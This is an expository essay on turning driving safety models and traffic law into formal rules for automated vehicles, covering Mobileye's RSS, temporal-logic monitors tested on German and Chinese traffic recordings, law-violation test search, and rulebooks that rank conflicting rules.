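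The formula also lets cars queue closely at a red light, which would break the 10-metre rule. With both cars at rest and the values from the first row, the safe distance is 1.5 metres.

### When the gap becomes too short

Under the 10-metre rule, a short gap was itself a violation. In RSS it is a "dangerous situation" that triggers a duty to act, and a car breaks the rules only if it fails to give what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. For the rear car, this means:

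1. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate beyond the limit.
2. After that, it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again.
3. If it comes to a stop while the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off.

The front car has a duty too. It must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.

A similar formula gives a safe distance sideways, and a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars travelling side by side in different lanes are always too close lengthwise, which isn't dangerous while they keep a safe distance sideways. If one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the rules require it to stop drifting. If a car instead closes in on one ahead in its own lane, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, so the rules require it to brake.

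This also determines who is to blame for a cut-in. If a driver moves into the lane 7 metres ahead of another car at speed, the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe, and the driver who keeps moving sideways has failed to respond. The car behind isn't to blame for the short gap, but the fifth rule still requires it to brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another crash.

Right of way works similarly. When the light turns green, a car has priority over cross traffic, but if it has room to stop, it must brake for another car stranded in the junction. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car isn't responsible for hitting her.

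### Why cars that comply don't collide

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction, showing that if the rear car is safe at the start of one stretch of driving, it will also be safe at the start of the next.

The rear car begins at rest and may set off only if the gap is safe. No collision can happen while the gap stays safe, because the gap must become unsafe before it closes. When it first becomes unsafe, it is still as long as the formula requires, which is just enough for the proper response to prevent a collision in the worst case. The response therefore ends with either a safe gap or a stopped car, and a stopped car waits until the gap is safe before moving. In both cases the car is back in its starting condition, so the same argument can be repeated for the whole journey.

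The rules are practical because the car only has to check its current situation and doesn't need to predict whether a harmless-looking move will lead to a crash a minute later.

The car applies the rules to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that if everyone complied, there would be no collisions.

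Other researchers have checked parts of this more rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions. It also turned the verified model into code for simulated cars, so that a failure in simulation would be traceable to the model. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds the conditions a junction must meet for such a proof to hold.

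A real car may still be unable to do what the proof requires. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to reduce this risk. A complicated driving program controls the car while the distance is safe, and a simple backup program takes over and gives the proper response when it isn't. The complicated program then needs no proof, although the backup program still depends on the brakes and the sensors.

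### Checking the rules against recorded traffic

Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the first two rules into signal temporal logic, so that a monitor could check recorded drives. The lengthwise rule has this form:

G ( gap safe now and unsafe at the next reading → proper response from the next reading until the gap is safe )

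Two cases needed extra clauses when the rule was written for a computer. The original definitions cover what to do when a situation becomes dangerous, but a recording may begin when two cars are already too close. The response also depends on which distance became unsafe last. In theory the two distances almost never become unsafe at the same instant, but when a monitor takes ten readings a second, both often change between one reading and the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues saw many such cases and allowed either response.

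They tested the formulas on motorway traffic from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. The recording they describe in detail has 43 vehicles in five occupied lanes. They assumed a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 5.5 metres per second squared, braking of at least 4 metres per second squared by the car behind, and braking of at most 10 metres per second squared by the car in front.

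In one case a car changed lanes about 20 metres ahead of another. Their positions imply average speeds of around 10 metres per second, for which the formula requires a gap of slightly more than 20 metres. The gap stayed close to this limit and went from safe to unsafe twice within a few seconds. The rear driver stayed within the acceleration limit throughout, but the requirement to brake after the response time switched between true and false three times. A driver who leaves a fairly ordinary gap in slow traffic can therefore move in and out of compliance without noticing.

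Hekmatnejad and colleagues found that violations were infrequent for the traffic and settings they chose. This is some evidence that the rules resemble what people already do. But they assumed a response time of half a second, which is quick for a human driver. With a response time of one second, two cars travelling at 10 metres per second would need a gap of 38 metres instead of 21, so much more of the same traffic would count as dangerous.

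A violation of the formula also doesn't show which car was at fault, because the formula places duties on both cars and either one can break it. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) rewrote it to constrain only the car under test and left the other simulated cars as free as possible. A tester can then separate crashes in which the software broke a rule from those that another car forced on it.

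*ScenePilot* (2026) reduces the distances to the physical minimum, because the original ones are deliberately cautious and would rule out many of the close calls that make useful tests. It looks for situations in which a car could avoid a crash but the tested software doesn't.

### Errors in what the car sees

The proof covers the car's decisions and assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. If the car fails to detect a stopped lorry, it cannot calculate the gap, and the rules do not require it to brake. Smaller errors can also make an unsafe gap look safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it realistic for affordable sensors to measure distances to within 10%, which is an error of up to 6 metres for a car 60 metres ahead.

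Mobileye's researchers reply that sensing is easier to test than planning. The car's decisions have little effect on what its camera sees, so engineers can test new sensing software on old recordings. The researchers also propose combining several sensing methods, which they say would reduce the recordings needed from about a billion hours to about 100,000. That reduction is plausible only if the methods seldom make the same mistake at the same time, and fog or low sun can affect more than one of them.

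### Roads, tyres and caution

Braking also varies with the road and the car. Suppose a car stays 60 metres behind another because its software calculates the gap using a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at only 4 on a wet patch while the car ahead brakes at 8 on dry road, the gap may need to be nearly 103 metres to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the car has to detect the road's condition to use the right ones.

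*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how nearby vehicles will move, estimates the braking and acceleration limits from recorded traffic. This makes the safe distances more realistic and less cautious, but it can also make them too short. If no vehicle in the recordings brakes harder than 6 m/s², the safe distance in the first row of the table falls from 102.75 to 84 metres, even though the car ahead may still be able to brake at 8 m/s².

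Choosing pessimistic values for everything would lengthen the gaps between cars and reduce the number a road can carry. At 30 metres per second, a lane of cars 4.5 metres long carries about 1,700 an hour with 60-metre gaps, but only about 1,000 with gaps of 102.75 metres. Human drivers would also keep moving into the longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that people on motorways commonly leave much less than 45 metres at this speed. With the other values unchanged, reducing the safe distance to 45 metres would require the rear car to brake at about 7.3 metres per second squared, nearly as hard as the car in front.

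They argue that self-driving cars can safely keep shorter gaps because they respond faster and brake more effectively. The formula supports this. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² and its response time falls from 1 second to half a second, the safe distance drops from 60 to 39 metres. This gain depends on every part of the system staying fast. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that hand some driving functions to remote computers. With the values in the first row of the table, each extra tenth of a second of delay would add almost 5 metres to the safe distance.

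### What blame leaves out

When Intel presented the model in 2017, it said the formula could bring certainty to questions of liability, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017). A manufacturer has an interest in a rule that shows when its cars are not at fault, and the rule can also leave nobody to blame for a crash.

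Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower, which couldn't see that vehicle and has no room to swerve, hits it. The follower was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. The proof that nobody crashes if everybody complies still holds, but it doesn't help an insurer decide who should pay.

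*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can blame a driver for departing from the proper response even when doing so helps someone. For example, a driver who is too close to the car in front might roll forward a little to let an ambulance through. The rules require her to stay where she is, so if the car in front then rolls back into her, she counts as having failed to respond.

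*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the original rules have a further weakness: they are equations of motion, from which one can't derive logical consequences. It therefore restates them in deontic logic, a notation for what someone must or may do. The temporal-logic version lets a computer check a recorded drive but doesn't deal with permissions.

### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time and the braking rates, since these define what every driver may expect of the others. Their examples show why someone should check the figures. For a pedestrian running along a residential street at 10 km/h, the paper gives a safe distance of about 15 metres, but its formula yields about 5 metres with the stated values.

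Companies have done part of this work through the IEEE, a professional body that publishes technical standards. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, describes the resulting standard, IEEE 2846, which appeared in April 2022. The standard lists the assumptions about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account in a set of driving scenarios, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. A company can use a model other than RSS as long as that model takes the same assumptions into account.

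The standard only partly answers the criticism about the parameters. Developers have to assume how hard the front car brakes, but one can choose 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s², which leads to very different distances. The standard also excludes errors of perception and prediction, and states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, explains how to decide which scenarios apply to a vehicle, how to update the assumptions as a scenario unfolds, and how to find and justify a range of values for them (IEEE, 2025). It too comes with no guarantee of safety.

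An amendment, IEEE 2846a, extends the standard to more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The group's status report for May 2026 lists the amendment as published that month (IEEE, 2026), but buyers could get only the approved draft until a formal edition came out in the summer.

The report also lists the eight companies that could vote in the group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not among them, and four other companies took part without a vote. IEEE (2022) reported that Francesca Favaro of Waymo replaced Jack Weast of Intel as the group's chair in 2022. The change suggests that the standard now depends less on Mobileye, whose model helped to inspire it. But the voters are still firms that build or supply automated vehicles, and regulators such as the US Department of Transportation attend only occasionally, as observers.

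Mobileye says that an industry alliance in China has approved a standard that uses RSS to define the safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response.

Even with agreed parameter values, RSS is mainly meant to prevent collisions. A car on an open road that leaves enough room can follow all five rules while driving well above the speed limit or overtaking on the wrong side. Engineers who want a car to obey the law therefore also have to formalize the traffic code.

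## Traffic law rewritten in temporal logic

Section 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly, but gives no distance in metres. The English translation in *SanDRA* (2025) includes the word "generally", which leaves room for exceptions without listing any. Unlike a court, which can decide after a crash whether the gap was large enough, a car's software has to decide while the car is moving.

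*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turned this article and others that apply on German motorways into nine formulas. The formulas are meant to express duties that drivers already have, so a lawyer can compare them with the legal text. Mobileye's rules, by contrast, started from common sense and have no basis in any national law.

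### From the article to a formula

Maierhofer and colleagues begin by collecting the law on a given duty. For following distance, they use section 4(1) and a matching article of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws. For some other rules, they also use court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers.

They then restate the duty more exactly in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it before it becomes a formula. They split Section 4(1) into two rules, because it also restricts when a driver may brake. The braking rule forbids a car to brake "abruptly without reason", which the researchers had to define. If no vehicle is ahead, "abruptly" means harder than 2 metres per second squared. If there is one, it means more than 2 metres per second squared harder than that vehicle is braking. The rule sets no limit for a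 car that is already too close to the vehicle ahead.

The distance rule gains an exception at this stage. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the driver behind has a fixed time to restore the required distance.

The next step is to define the predicates in terms of positions and speeds:

- Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if they share any lane, even partly.
- One vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is ahead of the other's front bumper.
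- A vehicle is "cutting in" if it occupies more than one lane, including the other vehicle's, and is pointing towards that vehicle's path.
- A vehicle "keeps a safe distance" if the gap is longer than a formula requires.

The last step joins the predicates into a temporal-logic formula:

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3] (cutting in ∧ P ¬cutting in) → keeps safe distance )

The symbol ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". O[0, 3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous reading". A vehicle has just started to cut in if it is cutting in now but wasn't at the previous reading. The formula means that the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds.

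The formula for the safe distance is similar to Mobileye's but simpler, as it leaves out any acceleration during the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the driver behind reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 10 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead can brake at 10.5. If both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 11.1 metres. Mobileye's formula gave 102.75 metres at the same speed with the more cautious values in the earlier example.

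The StVO contains neither these numbers nor the three seconds. The paper lists them as "user-defined parameters", separately from the plain-language rules. A lawyer could therefore approve the wording of the distance rule without noticing that it permits an 11-metre gap at motorway speed.

### What the monitor found on German motorways

A monitor works out each predicate at every reading and then applies the temporal operators. Suppose a car moves in 8 metres ahead of another, both at 30 metres per second. The driver behind does nothing for four seconds and then gradually slows down:

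| Time since the cut-in began | Speed of the car behind | Gap | Safe distance | Exception applies | Rule at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 8 m | 11.1 m | Yes | Satisfied |
| 4 s | 30 m/s | 8 m | 11.1 m | No | Violated |
| 6 s | 29 m/s | 9 m | 7.9 m | No | Satisfied |

The rule must always hold, so the monitor counts the whole drive as a violation. A short gap itself breaks this rule once the three seconds have passed, whereas under Mobileye's rules it only creates a duty to respond.

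Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly human-driven ones from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds. In total, 62.92% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, and 77.92% obeyed the speed rule, which includes the 80 km/h limit for lorries. About 95% avoided unnecessary braking, and over 99% obeyed the rule against passing on the right. 36.56% obeyed every rule checked.

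More than a third of drivers broke the distance rule, which is surprising given how lenient it is. One reason may be that the safe distance grows quickly when the car behind is faster. A car travelling at 36 metres per second needs a gap of about 53 metres behind a lorry travelling at 22, so a driver who closes in before pulling out to overtake can easily break the rule.

Most drivers who followed too closely did not also drive too fast. The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% broke at least one, so fewer than 2% broke more than one. This makes sense, since a driver stuck behind another car has little chance to speed.

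Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, reversing and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles in a jam, but the recordings contained none of these situations. These results therefore show only that the monitor raised no false alarms.

### From a theorem prover to junctions

This work grew out of earlier attempts to formalise the Vienna Convention. Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff formalised parts of it in 2015 and later used a theorem prover to show that their definition of a safe distance was correct (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*).

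In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote the rules with abstract statements such as "maintains a safe distance". They then replaced each statement with a concrete definition, verified the replacement with the theorem prover Isabelle, and used Isabelle to generate the monitor's code. This greatly reduces the risk that the code departs from the formula. Isabelle can't be used to prove that the formula matches the law, because the law isn't written in a language it can process.

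Junctions are harder to formalise than motorways, and they matter more for safety. Mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and another 18.9% involved manoeuvres such as turning, reversing or joining traffic. Following too closely caused 16.1%. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), which reports these figures, extends the earlier method to stop signs, traffic lights, priority and left turns. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers.

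The researchers rely more on court decisions here. For example, where no signs or lights determine priority, a German driver must give way to traffic from the right, and the researchers cite four court decisions for their version of that rule. The driver may enter the junction only if this doesn't "endanger" the other vehicle. They base their reading of "endanger" on the StVO, on a legal commentary and on a decision of the higher regional court in Schleswig. In the formula, a car endangers another if it makes the other brake at 1 metre per second squared or more within a distance of 15 metres, or if it leaves too little time between the two vehicles' use of the same space. The time limits are 1 second when the car goes first and half a second when it goes second. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, as they had for the motorway rules.

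The rules were tested on drone recordings of two German junctions. Almost all drivers gave way correctly, and about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, which requires a standstill for 3 seconds within a metre of the line. Of the rest, some rolled through slowly and others stopped on the line or just past it.

The 90% figure overstates how well drivers obey stop signs, because most of the vehicles never reached one and so couldn't break the rule. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles reach a stop sign and half of them roll through, compliance is still 90%, although half of the drivers who should have stopped didn't. A regulator who wants to know how people behave at stop signs should count only the vehicles that reach one.

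In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

### Taking the thresholds from real drivers

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), working in China, tried to replace hand-picked numbers with evidence. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* describes the monitor they built, which runs in the car and checks its driving against Chinese traffic law. They wanted it to serve regulators as well as manufacturers, and they point out that it is hard to persuade drivers that they broke the law if most people drive the same way.

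Some Chinese articles need no interpretation. One requires a gap of at least 50 metres on a motorway even below 100 km/h. At 97 km/h, the German formula would allow a gap of about 10 metres between two cars at the same speed. Others, such as the rule that a lane change must not "impede" vehicles in the new lane, are as vague as the German articles.

For vague articles that involve other vehicles, Yu and colleagues apply two principles. The car must not cause a crash, and it must not force another vehicle to change its behaviour, for example by braking or steering noticeably. They search recorded traffic for cases where either happened and choose a threshold that separates these cases from ordinary driving. Because a regulator might penalise people based on the result, they would rather miss some violations than accuse an innocent driver.

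The law forbids driving on a lane line on motorways, but a car has to cross the line to change lanes, so the formal rule needs a time limit. In 1,753 complete lane changes, vehicles took 2.8 seconds on average to cross, and 99.04% took no more than 6 seconds. A 6-second limit would therefore flag drivers who straddle the line but almost no one who is changing lanes.

The same figures cast some doubt on the German exception for cut-ins. The three seconds it allows start when the other car first touches the line. If lane changes in Germany take about as long as those in China, the driver behind has to restore the gap almost as soon as the other car finishes moving over.

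The monitor has what Yu and colleagues call a trigger-based design:

1. The researchers divide each article into the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it then requires. In this way they turned 25 articles on driving into 93 smaller rules.
2. As the car drives, the monitor works out which conditions currently hold.
3. It checks only the rules that apply, so a ban on left turns can't raise an alarm where left turns are legal.
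4. Rules share their common parts. Touching a lane line is part of changing lanes, which is part of overtaking, so the monitor doesn't have to check the same thing three times.

Yu and colleagues tested six representative articles on recordings of more than 80,000 vehicles and other road users from four Chinese motorways and four junctions. They report that the monitor picked out the right articles and judged violations correctly. They also installed it in a self-driving lorry and tested it on three typical violations under motorway conditions. Its output was stable and accurate, and each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, fast enough to warn the driving software in time for it to act.

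Thresholds based on ordinary driving are fairer to the person accused, but they can allow common bad habits. If a regulator set the German following distance so that 99% of drivers complied, it would have to permit most of the gaps that now count as violations. The ban on causing crashes wouldn't cover those gaps, since tailgating usually doesn't cause a crash.

### Searching for ways to break the law

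Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few of the situations in which driving software is likely to fail. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) searches for such situations in a simulator. It expresses Chinese traffic law in a language based on signal temporal logic, with built-in terms for what a driver notices, such as a stop line ahead or a pedestrian with priority.

The program first works out the different ways of breaking a formula. If the rule is "whenever a or b is true, c must be true", one violation is a without c and another is b without c. It then runs random traffic scenarios and uses robustness values to measure how close each came to each violation. It keeps the closest scenarios, combines them, changes details such as positions, speeds and weather, and runs the new scenarios. It repeats this until it has found every kind of violation or runs out of time.

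The program found two different failures at the yellow light. In one, the car had already reached the stop line when the light changed, but took so long to proceed that it crossed on red. In the other, it had room to stop but rushed through and caused an accident. A search that ended at the first violation would have missed one of them.

Sun and colleagues examined 60 rules relevant to automated driving and could express 57 of them in temporal logic. One of the three they couldn't express requires drivers to obey ferry staff. The simulator could test only 24 of the rules, and none of the 12 for motorways, because its maps lacked features such as railway crossings. Apollo, the driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu, broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated test cases caused accidents.

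The researchers gave Apollo the true positions of everything around it, so faulty cameras can't explain these failures. But the counts don't show how often Apollo would break the law on a normal drive, because the program was searching for violations and could put any obstacle anywhere, including a meteorite on a crossing.

Some of the failures may also be violations of the formula and not of the law. Chinese law allows a driver to turn right at a red light if nobody is in the way. Sun and colleagues write this roughly as:

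G ( red light ∧ at the junction ∧ turning right ∧ nobody with priority ahead → F[0, 2] moving )

This requires the car to start moving within two time steps, so a cautious car that waits for green breaks the formula while obeying the law. The formulas for green and yellow lights also require the car to do what the law only permits. Sun and colleagues recognise that hesitating at a yellow light is only inefficient, whereas rushing through it is dangerous, but a total of 14 broken laws doesn't distinguish between the two.

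### Predicted futures

The monitors described so far check what a car has done. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks what will happen if the car takes each action available to it. Its example uses a safety rule, rather than an article of law, that requires the car to always be more than two seconds from a collision at its current course and speed.

A car travelling at 5 metres per second approaches a fork, with a vehicle just beyond it on each side. The vehicle on the left is also travelling at 5 metres per second, and the one on the right at 2. Both are 5.5 metres ahead, measured between bumpers. If the car goes left, the gap stays the same. If it goes right, it closes the gap at 3 metres per second and would hit the other vehicle after about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule. MakSafe reports that left is safe and right is unsafe, whereas a monitor that gave one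 verdict for the whole scene would have to call it either safe or unsafe.

Each check takes well under a millisecond, but only because it assumes that the other vehicles keep their current acceleration. The result for the left turn is therefore unreliable if the vehicle there suddenly brakes.

In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) simplify the road by dividing a motorway into a grid of cells, which lets a program search through many possible manoeuvres. They recommend the method for work done in advance, such as generating test cases.

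### Can a language model translate the law?

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes so much work that most researchers choose a small part of it, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) observe in their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. In 2020, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* that nobody could automatically turn written standards into formal specifications.

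The survey describes a system by Cai and others that looks up the relevant traffic law and has a language model interpret it for the car. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the model reads the law on school buses, advises the car to stop and explains why. The system handles laws that differ from place to place well. However, the model interprets the law during the drive and produces no formula that a lawyer could inspect beforehand. Manas and colleagues regard the approach as experimental.

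*SanDRA* reverses the roles by having the language model propose what the car should do and the program check the proposal against formalised rules, including the German distance rule. The model's mistakes then matter less, provided the formulas are correct.

If a language model writes the formulas themselves, its error rate has to include mistakes of meaning as well as grammar. A program can easily detect a missing bracket, but it can't detect that "may turn right" has become "must turn right", a change that human experts made in LawBreaker.

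### Vague on purpose

A lawyer might object that traffic law is vague for good reason, since nobody can list in advance every circumstance that makes a gap too short. The law states the aim and lets a court consider the fog, the tyres and what the driver could see, whereas a formula applies the same test to everyone.

Maierhofer and colleagues attribute the vagueness more narrowly to the limited evidence courts have when deciding cases. Nobody measured the gap before the crash, so a rule in metres would have been of little use. They argue that an exact rule now makes sense because an automated car records its surroundings. This addresses the missing evidence but not the problem of unforeseen circumstances. A recording can show that a driver took four seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in, but not whether that was reasonable with a lorry close behind.

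The usual reply is that the car's software has to use some interpretation of the law anyway, as it does for "reasonable care". I think this is right, but it only shows that the car needs a formula, not that a court should use the same one to decide whether somebody broke the law. A car can keep a longer gap than the law requires with little inconvenience, but a regulator needs to be sure there was a violation before punishing anyone.

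In a German project, a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems helped researchers formalise 111 motorway rules from the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, according to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote each one twice, with one version to detect when a car has certainly obeyed the rule and another to detect when it has certainly broken it. For example, at a given speed, a gap of more than 60 metres might count as certainly legal and a gap of less than 15 metres as certainly illegal. The car can aim for more than 60 metres, the regulator can act below 15, and a court can still decide the cases in between.

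I think this is the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the people who choose the two limits resist the temptation to bring them together. It also can't capture a driver's reasons. Fisher and colleagues point out that a car may speed because it has misread the limit or because it has judged that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A monitor that measures only speed can't distinguish these cases.

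German law at the time didn't allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency. An engineer who disagrees with that, or whose car can avoid a stopped lorry only by crossing a solid line, has to decide which rule the car should break.

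## Ranking driving rules that conflict

A delivery van stops in a lane beside a solid line, and a self-driving car comes up behind it. The oncoming lane is empty, but the law forbids crossing the line. A car that must obey every rule waits until the van moves, which may take hours if the van has broken down. Adding a rule that the car must eventually reach its destination doesn't help. If the van never moves, every option breaks one of the two rules, and a true-or-false verdict on whether the car obeyed them all is false for every option, so it can't be used to choose between them.

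In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules to determine which one the car should break when they conflict. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, and used the method on its cars.

### Scores and ranks

In their system, a rule gives every possible trajectory a score for how badly it violates the rule, and zero means full compliance. The score for a speed limit could be the time the car spends above it, or that time multiplied by the most the car exceeds it. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still lowers its score by slowing down. The system never rules out a trajectory completely, because the car has to do something even when all its options are bad.

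A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of importance. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, wherever it scores worse on a rule, it scores better on a more important one. Suppose the van will leave after 60 seconds, and the car can either wait or spend 3 seconds over the line:

| Rule | Wait | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Lane-keeping (time over the line) | 0 s | 3 s |
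| Progress (delay) | 60 s | 0 s |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, but neither option violates that rule, so the second rule decides. If the second rule is lane-keeping, the car waits, because 0 seconds over the line is better than 3. If it is progress, the car crosses, because no delay is better than 60 seconds. The trajectories and their scores are the same under both rankings.

### What a rulebook leaves undecided

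A rulebook can have a partial order, which leaves some pairs of rules unranked. If lane-keeping and progress are unranked, neither waiting in the lane nor crossing the line is better, and the car may do either. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because a regulator can set the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers.

They give the example of a car that must pass an obstacle. It can squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Their first rulebook ranks both options above staying stuck, but doesn't rank them against each other. A company can then rank lane-keeping above clearance, so that the car squeezes past, or the reverse, so that it crosses the boundary.

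"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" allows three kinds of change to a rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. It proves that none of these reverses a preference the rulebook already expressed. A country could therefore start from an international rulebook and add its own rules, and a company could then add rules on passenger comfort below those. But if the international rulebook already included comfort, a new national traffic law would have to rank below it, or the guarantee would no longer hold.

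### Planning the least serious violation

A minimum-violation planner searches for the trajectory that breaks the rules least seriously. If every rule has its own rank, the planner compares trajectories lexicographically. It considers the second rule only if two trajectories tie on the first, and the third only if they also tie on the second.

The traditional method takes one rule at a time. It finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, keeps only the trajectories that achieve it, and searches those for the smallest violation of the next rule. With twelve rules, it needs twelve searches for every plan. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, combine them into one:

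1. They score each rule with a modified robustness value that reflects how long a violation lasts as well as how large it is.
2. They divide the violations of each rule into grades, with 0 for none.
3. They combine the grades into a single number in which the more important rules occupy the higher digits.
4. A search program tries many random variations of a trajectory, moves towards those with the lowest numbers, and gradually makes the variations smaller.

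In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and progress ranks above lane-keeping. Collisions are graded 0 or 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane-keeping 0 to 3, with higher grades for worse violations. A trajectory's score is 32 times the collision grade, plus 4 times the progress grade, plus the lane-keeping grade. A car that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane has grades of 0, 1 and 1, which gives 5. A car that stays in its lane and makes little progress has grades of 0, 5 and 0, which gives 20. A collision adds 32 and the other two rules together add at most 27, so any trajectory with a collision is worse than any without one.

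Halder and colleagues tested the planner with twelve rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the traditional method, which failed to find a plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where the traditional method succeeded, the two methods' plans were almost equally good. Both planners use the same random search, so a different version of the traditional method might fail less often.

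The new planner is still slow for use on the road. In the simulations, the car follows each plan for only 0.2 seconds, but the planner takes longer than that to produce one on a workstation. Halder and colleagues intend it as a backup for when an ordinary planner can't satisfy every rule. They also want a safety operator or an automatic check to approve each deliberate violation before the car carries it out.

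The main tests use a different ranking from the example. Staying in lane is sixth of the twelve rules and keeping to the schedule is last, so a car that strictly followed this ranking would stay behind the delivery van.

### Small breaches and large ones

Strict ranking can produce absurd choices. If lane-keeping outranks progress, the car will wait an hour rather than cross the line for a tenth of a second. With the order reversed, it will drive on the wrong side of the road for half a minute to save one second, provided it doesn't expect a collision. Halder and colleagues give an abstract case in which violations of 3.005 and 100 are preferred to violations of 3.006 and 2, because only the first figure in each pair counts.

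Their grades are partly meant to answer this objection. Driving 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h over a speed limit can receive the same grade, so the next rule determines the choice, while driving 10 km/h over receives a worse grade. But grade 0 is only for perfect compliance, so the car will still wait an hour to avoid touching the line. To prevent this, the rule itself needs a tolerance, such as allowing the car up to 5 seconds over the line to pass a stationary vehicle. Grades can also hide important differences. The tests used only two grades for collisions, so the planner treated a light bump and a fatal crash as equally bad.

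Another option is to replace strict ranks with weights. Suppose each second over the line adds 100 penalty points and each second of delay adds 1. A three-second crossing adds 300 points, so the car waits if the van will leave in 60 seconds but crosses if it will stay for 10 minutes. This is closer to what a sensible driver would do. However, a large enough gain on a minor rule can justify breaking a major one, just as a high bid could outweigh the penalty for excluding people from housing advertisements.

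Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, accept this risk in exchange for speed. Most of them work at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. Their planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and weights the higher tiers much more heavily. It squares each violation, so very small violations add almost no penalty, and compliance settles slightly below 100% even for the safety rules.

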